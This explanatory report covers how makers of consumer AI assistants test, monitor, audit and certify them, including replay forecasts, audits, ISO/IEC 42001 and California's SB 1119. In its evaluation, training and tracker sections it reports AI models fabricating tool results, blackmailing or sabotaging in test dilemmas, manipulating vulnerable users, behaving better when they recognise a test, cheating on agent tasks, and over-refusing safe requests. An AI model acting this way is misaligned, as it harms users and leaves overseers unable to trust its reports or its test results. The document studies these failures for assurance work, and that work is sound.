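The maker could change the prompt today and add the database next month. For this fault, the database is probably the best lasting fix, because staff can check its entries one by one. Training makes more sense if the same weakness appears across many subjects, for example if the assistant also overlooks allergens in branded foods.

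Suppose the new prompt fixes nearly all the dangerous cases, but the assistant now refuses a third of the hidden safe combinations. Some people will then skip a medicine they need. The engineers have to revise the prompt and test it again, preferably on hidden scenarios that didn't influence the revision.

After release, staff watch for the general fault, not just the original question. The rarer the fault was, the longer they must watch. If reviewers had been confirming five cases a day, one day without a case is good evidence of improvement. If users had been complaining twice a month, staff need about six weeks without a complaint to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all, and three months to be as confident that it has halved. The complaint figures assume that users are as willing to complain as before.

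The monitoring system may need repair too. In Srivastava's proposed learning loop, an incident leads to new test scenarios and invalidates old evidence, and the company separately tests whether its monitors work.

### Tests built from real conversations

Tests based on incidents cover faults that people have already noticed. To look for others, a company can replay real past conversations using a new model, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks before releasing Astra. OpenAI researchers described such "production evaluations" in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, refined that work's categories of misbehaviour and measured how well replays predict what happens after release.

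Researchers picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the next answer. Software searched the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted 20 known kinds. After release, the researchers compared the results with those from applying the same graders to real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

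#### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, a forecast off by that factor would be about 15 or 6.7. The errors vary, as the results for GPT-5.4 show.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
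|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting facts it indicated were false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. It missed a rise of about 2.5 times in answers that encourage emotional reliance, one of the harms that matter most in a consumer chatbot. Its worst error was to underestimate calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something.

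In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

The replay did less well against the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially but in only three of the nine that didn't. Before release, a company doesn't know which categories will change, so it can't choose the better forecast for each. It could still use a predicted jump as a reason to investigate before shipping.

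Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, which makes selective reporting harder. They revised the forecasts after the release but before seeing the results, and corrected errors in the comparison data after seeing them. The final comparison with the usual tests favours their method, but they say it should not count as confirmation because of these changes.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product, and changes in what users asked mattered less. Even with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can fix some of the differences between the two systems, but a product that searches the web is hard to copy because the pages change. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions, a model simulated the tools. When that model had the original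 results, the code files and other records, a judging model mistook the replay for the real session 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them.

Replays have the advantage of looking real. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same rate as for real conversations, compared with 99% or more for conventional tests. Replays can also uncover new faults. The researchers found that an automated search of replays would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how likely replays are to catch a rarer one.

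#### Rare faults and missing conversations

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The medicine fault could easily be that rare. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions deliberately sample riskier conversations and then correct for the resulting bias.

Suppose 0.5% of the example assistant's conversations mention two medicines. The maker replays 10,000 of these and finds eight dangerous approvals, a rate of 0.08%. That is equivalent to four per million conversations overall (0.0008 × 0.005). A random sample of 10,000 from all conversations would contain 0.04 such approvals on average, so the maker would almost certainly find none. The targeted sample still misses people who mention a new medicine but forget to mention the others they take.

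Replaying one answer also can't show how the user would have responded to it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not make forecasts meaningfully more accurate, but they were forecasting misbehaviour in individual answers, not harms that develop more slowly.

Privacy rules limit which conversations the researchers can use. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information automatically. They left out temporary chats and business accounts. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. If so, the replay contains too few of the conversations in which a bad answer could do the most harm.

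A test set can also keep someone's private conversation in use for years. For cases based on complaints, the maker can invent a new person and keep only the details that matter, such as the brand name and the early mention of tablets. The team should run the rewritten case on the faulty version. If that version answers correctly, the rewriting has removed whatever caused the fault.

Outsiders can do a rougher version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When comparing two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for a single comparison.

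### How a score improves when the product doesn't

A test case can leak into training if an engineer copies an incident into both the test set and the training data, or if a model writes training examples from the incident report. A company may also publish the case and later collect it from the web as training text. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this last kind of leak by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. A company can also put a unique string of random characters in every test file and search the training data for it, though this won't find paraphrased copies.

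Scores can also rise without any leak. Suppose engineers try ten prompts on 80 independent hidden cases, and every prompt would pass 85% of such cases in the long run. The best of the ten will typically score about 91% by chance. If the team reports that score, it claims a six-point improvement that doesn't exist. The team can avoid this by choosing the prompt first, then testing it once on a separate set of cases.

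#### Training on cases that resemble the test

The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that a fix can work on a test but have little effect beyond it. Their test averaged results for three kinds of misconduct by an AI agent in fictional dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and repeated the test. The amounts of training material are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

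| Training material | Amount | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

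Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on Anthropic's separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the company loses a way of detecting the problem and doesn't get a much safer model. They report the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released product that Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

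In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, so the data looked much less like the test. Training on it matched the best test result with one twenty-eighth as much material and gave the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. A model drafted each one and then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct on the test was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

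Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also carried over to other situations. In one experiment, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right teaches more than examples of the action alone, but say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

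They accept direct training on test-like cases for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The brand-name fault may be narrow enough for this. If the assistant is generally careless about checking facts, training it on 60 medicine scenarios will probably hide the problem in the one subject where staff are looking for it.

The better result may also be overstated, because the researchers tried many versions of their training data against the same misconduct test and may have favoured versions that happened to suit it. The audit is a useful check on this, but it comes from the same company and covers a limited set of faults.

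#### How far improvements carry over

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results from training aimed directly at test scores. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The agents improved several safety scores at once, and their best methods also worked on a test they hadn't optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents.

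Working to raise a test score can therefore produce a real improvement. Working on several tests at once may help, because a trick that raises the score on one test is less likely to raise it on all of them. However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure, and a company usually has no such test for a fault it has just discovered.

The result can also depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different set of principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models generalised to different values. A company that reuses a successful repair on a new model therefore has to test the repair again.

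Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey's overall judgement is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over and others don't, but it suggests that their success with the advice data is not yet typical, even at the company where they achieved it. A maker should assume that a repair works only in a narrow context until hidden cases from other subjects show otherwise.

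### Training on users' approval

Users' ratings are plentiful and come from real use, so they seem a natural way to teach a model what people want. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who later worked on OpenAI's replay study, investigated what such training can do in a 2024 paper with other colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models it tested are now outdated, but its method isolates the effect of ratings better than any product launch could.

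In one study, researchers trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training, or a second model that screened out bad examples, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

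This kind of fault is hard to see in an average. If the example assistant manipulated 2% of its users in half of their conversations, and everyone used it equally often, 99% of all conversations would look normal. Reviewers would have a better chance of noticing the manipulation if they examined conversations with isolated or distressed users separately.

Evidence from real products has since been consistent with this. OpenAI thinks that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, and the study of Claude.ai conversations found higher ratings where Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, and the Claude.ai study did not retrain a model, so neither is a controlled experiment on training. We can reasonably conclude that ratings can reward flattery, but we cannot say how much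 of any product's flattery they cause.

OpenAI still finds the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The maker of the example assistant could have staff investigate thumbs-down answers and turn confirmed faults into tests. Rewarding the model for every thumbs-up is more dangerous, because a user who likes being told that the cold medicine is safe will give that wrong answer a thumbs-up.

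### Measuring whether a company learns

A company can hold a meeting after every failure and still repeat the same mistakes. Four measures would help show whether it is improving.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first affected user to the moment staff recognise a fault | It leaves out faults nobody has found |
| Time to correct | From detection until every user has a working repair | Staff may close the case after a partial repair |
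| Repeat failures | The share of confirmed failures that match a general fault already on record | Narrow descriptions make repeats look new |
| First found by users | The share of confirmed failures that users reported before any internal check caught them | It falls if users stop complaining |

According to OpenAI, the rollout of the sycophantic GPT-4o update began on a Thursday, and by Sunday the company knew that something was wrong, so detection took about three days. The full rollback finished about two days later, though a change to the system prompt had reduced the harm sooner. When requests to Claude were misrouted in August 2025, detection alone took more than three weeks.

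Comparing detection times from year to year can mislead. A fault introduced last month can't yet have taken three months to detect, so the most recent faults always seem to have been found quickly. The maker can avoid this error by measuring the share of faults found within a fixed period after they were introduced. For example, it might compare the share of January to March faults that staff found within 30 days with the same figure for April to June. It should revise the earlier figures whenever someone finds another fault from those months.

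Whether a failure counts as a repeat depends on the general description written at the start of the learning stage. If that description is only "wrong answer about one cold medicine", a mistake about another brand counts as new. Detection failures can also repeat. Anthropic, for example, had trouble recognising early complaints in both 2025 and 2026.

The maker could tell whether its internal checks are improving by tracking the share of failures that users find first. If users were first to report 26 of 40 failures one year and 15 of 50 the next, the share would have fallen from 65% to 30%. Staff could produce the same fall by recording dozens of trivial faults they found themselves, so the maker should calculate the share separately for serious failures.

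A maker that replays conversations before release can add a fifth measure, the gap between the rates it forecasts and the rates it later observes. If the gap doesn't shrink over several releases, the new tests are not making the product more predictable.

Outsiders can't calculate most of these figures from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published postmortems. The postmortems describe failures the companies chose to explain, without a full list of confirmed failures to compare them with, so readers can't work out a repeat rate or the share of failures that users found first. A postmortem written days after a failure also can't show whether the promised tests later caught anything. To show that, the company would have to publish a follow-up months later listing the faults each new test had stopped before release.

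After incidents with a new model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use and turned the observed failures into tests. It reported that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour when the model went back into use. But it also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training during the pause, so the new tests may explain only part of the improvement.

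## Auditing the assurance process

A company that tracks how quickly it corrects faults still has to convince people who can't see its records. An independent auditor can check those records. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that an audit does not hold anyone to account by itself. A regulator, a customer or the company has to use the information it produces.

### Three questions for an auditor

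An auditor can ask whether the product behaves as its maker claims, whether the maker's controls exist and work, and whether the maker acts on what it learns. Favourable findings on one of these questions can hide problems with the others.

An auditor checks the example assistant's behaviour by grading its answers. But the assistant might stay within its limit this month by luck, even if its alarm is broken and nobody reads the complaints.

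The auditor has to test the controls, because a control can exist without working. Anthropic's canary releases, for example, failed to catch the misrouting of August 2025.

The auditor checks whether the organisation acts on warnings by tracing what staff did with them. OpenAI, for example, shipped the GPT-4o update of April 2025 even though its testers had doubts about it.

Kim and colleagues examine both a company's process and its results, because each gives only partial evidence of quality. They assume that a good process leads to good results, but acknowledge that proving this would take long studies across many fields.

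### Who carries out the audit

Auditors distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internals, the code and the training. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as reading internal documents under a contract.

| | Internal audit | Commissioned outside audit | Uninvited testing |
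|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak if the auditors report to the product's managers | Limited, because the company chooses the auditor and negotiates the terms | Strong towards the company, though funders may have interests of their own |
| Access | Up to white-box, including staff and records | Usually grey-box | Black-box |
| Cost | Staff time | Fees, and staff time for interviews and records | From a few test accounts to large prize funds |
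| Best suited to | Frequent checks of controls | Tracing decisions and checking the company's own figures | Behaviour that users can see |

If the product team checks its own assurance process, Diakopoulos would call that evaluation or assurance instead of an audit. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. It helps to have the model itself when testing whether further training can remove its safeguards. The auditor needs the staff's records to find out whether anyone responded to last month's alarm. If the maker rents its model, the auditor may also need access to the supplier.

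Outsiders can test a product cheaply without the company's invitation. The Youth AI Safety Institute needed little more than about a dozen accounts to discover that ChatGPT's alerts to parents were not arriving, but it could not tell why. In a larger and more expensive test, Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,800, or about $2.80 per success, excluding staff and computing costs.

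Commissioned reviewers can have very little access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked solely from Anthropic's own report. With only the report, reviewers can judge whether the argument follows from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is right. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers' conclusions did not change. They expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced that it will give outside evaluators more information. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

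### One audit of the example assistant

Suppose an outside auditor has a month with the maker's records. All the figures here are invented.

The maker's change log lists 240 changes in the past year. The auditor compares it with the server records, which list 251, so the log is incomplete. The auditor then picks one of the 251 at random, because a company choosing for itself would probably offer the change with the best paperwork. The selected change is a line added to the system prompt on 12 January to make answers shorter.

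| Record | What the auditor finds | What this would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Staff classed the line as a patch and listed no claim that it might affect | Nobody recorded the risk that shorter answers would leave out warnings |
| Test results | 5,000 prompts, no unsafe answers | The version passed a test that can only support a limit of 6 per 10,000 |
| Approval | A manager signed at 4.10 pm, and the test finished at 5.45 pm | The manager approved the release without the final results |
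| Release | 1% of traffic for one day, then everyone, although the plan required ten days | Staff could skip a step without anything stopping them |
| Alarms | The alarm went off on day 9, and an engineer blamed flu season without reading any conversations | The alarm worked, but the response to it did not |
| Complaints | 14 users had reported missing warnings about alcohol before anyone grouped the complaints | The company had evidence of the fault and did not use it |
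| Correction | Staff removed the line on day 23 and added six test cases, which the current version passes | Staff made a repair, though six cases cannot show how rare the fault now is |

This proves that staff could bypass the release gate, but not that the assistant exceeded its limit in January. The auditor can't tell from one change how often staff bypass the gate. If managers approved one change in five before the results were in, the auditor would have to examine 14 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one early approval.

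#### Rerunning a sample of tests

The auditor next takes 400 of the 5,000 stored answers at random and has new graders mark them without seeing the original grades. If they find two unsafe answers, the reported result of zero is wrong. The best estimate is then 25 unsafe answers in the full set, with a plausible range of about 3 to 90. If they find none, the auditor can be 95% confident that the original graders missed at most about 35 unsafe answers.

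The auditor also reruns the 400 prompts on the January version. The answers will differ in wording, so the auditor compares failure rates. If the maker can no longer restore that version, nobody can reproduce the result that justified the release, and the auditor records a finding about the controls even if the original test was sound.

#### Planting a known fault

To test the monitoring, the auditor writes 60 conversations with unsafe answers, modelled on failures that the maker has confirmed in several subjects. The auditor adds them to the stream of conversations that the classifier checks, so no user sees them. One senior manager knows about the test, but the monitoring staff do not.

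Suppose the classifier flags 45 of the 60 planted answers, or 75%, and reviewers confirm them all. The maker has been assuming that the classifier catches 90% of unsafe answers. If that were true, a result this poor would occur about once in 1,500 tests. Reviewers confirm 90 real cases on an average day. If the classifier catches 75%, there are about 120 unsafe answers a day, not the 100 implied by the 90% assumption. Because only 60 answers were planted, the daily figure could be anywhere from about 105 to 145, but that whole range is over the limit. This conclusion holds only if the planted answers are as hard to recognise as real ones.

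The planted cases raise that day's confirmed count to about 135, which is above the control chart's limit of 118, so the alarm goes off. If the person on duty then takes four days to open a case that the rules require them to open within one, the auditor learns that the software raised the alarm but the organisation responded too slowly.

Researchers at Meta used similar planting to test how well AI models detect cheating by other AI agents. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that they collected 169 logs of agents doing research, 41 with real cheating and 128 with cheating the researchers had inserted. They edited the later output to keep each log consistent. A log contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. The best detector, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false accusations. An auditor who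 uses a model to read a company's logs should therefore expect it to miss things. Including some real failures, as Meta did, lets an auditor check whether the planted ones are easier to find.

### A prototype for outside assurance

The assistant's audit began with a change that had already shipped. Kim and colleagues designed an audit method for outsiders that begins earlier, with an organisation's reasons for wanting an AI system.

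The assessor identifies and interviews people in six roles, from leaders to the communities the system affects. The interviews cover every stage from the original purpose to monitoring, and a chart of responsibilities shows which stages to ask each person about. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. For each topic, the assessor grades the process and the outcome separately, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". In the final report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends improvements. The lowest grade is for inadequate access, so a company can't get a better result by withholding its records.

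Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. They learned that leaders had pushed for the tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Staff had not consulted the intended users enough, and the tool's designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One future user wanted to know how the model would affect people later, but had no way to find out.

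Testing the systems' outputs would not have revealed these problems. The interviews also showed that it helps to start early, because teams had changed in both organisations and some of the people who remained struggled to remember old decisions.

Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation of the method. Most considered it comprehensive and usable. But one found it less applicable to general-purpose AI, which would include the example assistant, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

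In the two trials, Kim and colleagues collected no data on outcomes, such as the models' recorded performance, so half of the grading scheme remains largely untested. They also carried out the trials themselves and had no comparison group. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that partly funded the research. The trials are reasonable evidence that interviews can reveal problems that tests miss. Finding out whether organisations then fix those problems, and whether their products improve, would require the long comparative studies that Kim and colleagues recommend.

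### Auditing continuously

Traditional audits usually take place every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. If a fault appeared at a random time, the next audit would then be three to six months away on average. All three changes that harmed Claude Code in 2026 came and went within seven weeks. An annual audit of only the current product would probably have missed them.

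Fraunhofer's process has two phases. In the first, the company and its assessors identify the risks, turn them into measurable requirements and set up the monitoring. In the second, software continuously collects evidence about the data, the model, its test results and its robustness, converts it into a standard format and passes it to outside auditors through a single interface. The auditors report to an authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke a certificate.

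For the example assistant, one requirement might be that the classifier flags at least 90% of planted unsafe answers each week. The auditors would learn of a fall to 75% within days. But automatic checks cover only what somebody defined in advance, and they rely on evidence from the company's own systems. If a measuring tool is faulty, the auditors will receive wrong figures every day. They also won't learn that an engineer dismissed an alarm without reading any conversations unless they inspect the records.

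Vadlamani and colleagues' position paper offers a statistical way to think about such audits. An auditor states a constraint, such as a limit on unsafe answers, and keeps estimating the risk that the product violates it. Someone intervenes when the risk becomes too high. The auditor might report a 30% chance that the assistant is over its limit, which is more informative than reporting a pass based on the same data.

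One auditing technique uses conformal prediction, in which a classifier gives a set of possible labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The auditor uses fresh cases to check whether that probability is about the same for different groups of people. The maker could use this technique to see whether its age-estimation software works as well for teenagers who write in Spanish as for those who write in English. The guarantee holds only if the fresh cases are interchangeable with those used to set up the method, so it can fail when people change how they use the product.

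Open-ended answers are harder to audit because, as Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge, there is no trusted definition of safe behaviour to measure against. They count an audit as a success if developers use its findings to produce a model that passes. This is risky because developers can also learn to pass the audit without making the model safer. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An auditor can reduce this risk by changing the test cases and keeping some of them secret.

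### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers topics such as policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits and correcting problems. A certificate means that an outside body examined the organisation's AI management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard.

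The certificate is therefore useful evidence that controls exist, and some evidence that the organisation acts on problems. It does not give a failure rate for any product. The maker of the example assistant could hold the certificate while the assistant gave three unsafe answers per 10,000 conversations, as long as the maker had a proper process for measuring and dealing with them. A buyer should also read the certificate's scope, because it may not include the team that makes the product.

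Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, compared ten governance instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and several certification schemes. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's life, but gave it the lowest rating for measuring real-world impact and for helping buyers tell products apart. In their view, a company could meet all the standard's requirements and still sell a product with no measurable benefit.

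#### The case for a different certificate

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that the market does not reward careful companies. Buyers can't tell a careful company from one that only claims to be careful, so they discount both companies' claims, and the careful one can't recover its costs. They cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary disclosure can also put honest companies at a disadvantage, because publishing a product's weaknesses gives critics and plaintiffs material that they don't get from competitors that stay silent.

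The proposed remedy is an independent certificate with several tiers. The lowest would require sound governance and risk control, and higher ones would require increasingly strong evidence that people benefit. None of the ten instruments combined these elements with a mark that buyers recognise. The LEED rating for green buildings already has such tiers. SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data, spread without a legal requirement because business customers began to insist on it.

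One objection is that companies don't yet have the measurements such a certificate would need. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading laboratories already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which outsiders could standardise and verify. This is convincing for the lowest tier, but for the higher tiers a chatbot maker would need to know what happened to people who followed the chatbot's advice, and makers usually don't have that information.

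Another objection is that governments should set the rules. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law has more authority than certification, but they think certification can start before legislation is ready. The SOC 2 comparison is weaker for consumer products because people who use a free chatbot have no purchasing department to demand an audit. LEED and SOC 2 show that a certificate can become popular, but that popularity doesn't show that it makes products better.

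### Gray Swan's public tracker

Outsiders can also test the same models repeatedly without an invitation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks in 78 model reports. The company writes the tests, runs them on new releases and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Some tests cover matters that directly affect consumers. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are ways of manipulating users.

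Repeating a test on successive models can show whether their behavior has improved. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent could take a forbidden shortcut. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the improvement over Opus 5 is probably real, but the order of models with similar scores may be due to chance.

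A good result on one test does not guarantee good results on others. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material an agent reads, but they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models. In its November challenge, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Against the most resistant model, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded. Even at that low rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

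The tracker covers only the first of the auditor's three questions, and only for models. It can't show whether a company investigates complaints, and a consumer app may behave differently from the model inside it. A model can also recognise a test even when the test questions are private. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. In peralice's experiment, it cheated far less when told that the task was part of a benchmark, so the low rate in Gray Swan's runs may be partly because the model recognised the test.

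Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. According to Faisal, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may be customers.

### Weak audits and captured auditors

The best-known evidence on mandatory AI audits comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law requiring employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. For the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and for the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

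The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall within the law's narrow definition. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rules. For another 2024 paper, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software makers, and that their methods varied widely. The law also doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly.

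Enforcement was weak too. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. This experience is a strong argument against relying on a duty to publish, but a weaker one against audits themselves, because most of the employers in the student survey had published no audits that could be judged.

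An audit can also be weak because the auditor depends on the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluators. The standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they evaluate, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't remove the fear that an evaluator will lose its next invitation if it writes a harsh report.

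Some evaluators respond by disclosing their ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out funding that gives a donor control over Transluce's findings. It reports that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and none from the companies themselves. This unusual openness lets readers take the ties into account, but over a third of the revenue still came from people who may have a personal stake in companies whose models Transluce tests.

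Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that certifiers can be captured too. They call for public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts, independent oversight and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdict. The last is the easiest to test, because two auditors could examine the example assistant's January change separately and compare their findings. To address auditors' fear of losing access, someone other than the company would have to choose the auditor or guarantee access in advance. A law can guarantee access, as the EU's does for audits of very large online platforms.

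Companies can also limit what an audit covers. If the maker of the example assistant had asked only for a check of the 5,000 test answers, the auditor would never have seen the dismissed alarm. Companies say they can't open all their records because the records contain trade secrets, security details and users' private conversations. These are good reasons to let auditors read sensitive records on the company's premises and keep details out of the public report, but not to hide the audit's scope or main findings.

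The METR review of Anthropic's report usefully stated what Anthropic had the right to remove and that it had removed nothing. The assistant's auditor could publish a similar statement and list the records that the maker refused to show.

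## What the law requires of consumer AI products

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires companies whose chatbots children use to assess risks before a release, document what they did about those risks and submit to independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. A company that invites an auditor can usually decide what the auditor examines, but the law limits that choice for the companies it covers.

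The legislature named the act after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. ChatGPT had allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in negotiating the text. OpenAI supported the negotiated text, a year after arguing against state AI laws.

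Many descriptions of the act are out of date because legislators amended it on 17 and 28 August, days before the final votes, as LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records. Even GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the final text, has a summary that refers to annual risk assessments, although the final text contains none.

### Which companies the act covers

The act covers "companion chatbots", a term from an earlier California law, SB 243. The term means an AI system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A chatbot can meet this definition even if its maker sells it for other purposes. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026), and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026),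 names ChatGPT and Gemini as products that can qualify. The example assistant remembers past conversations and talks to people every evening, so its maker should assume the act applies. Customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it bars under-18s, it only has to check ages and publish how it does so. According to Forlini, Anthropic negotiated its way out of the act because it does not allow users under 18. But the final text still requires Anthropic to check ages if Claude counts as a companion chatbot.

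SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and parts of it remain in force. Companies must still tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. From July 2027, they must also send the state an annual report. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the report includes the number of times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing them.

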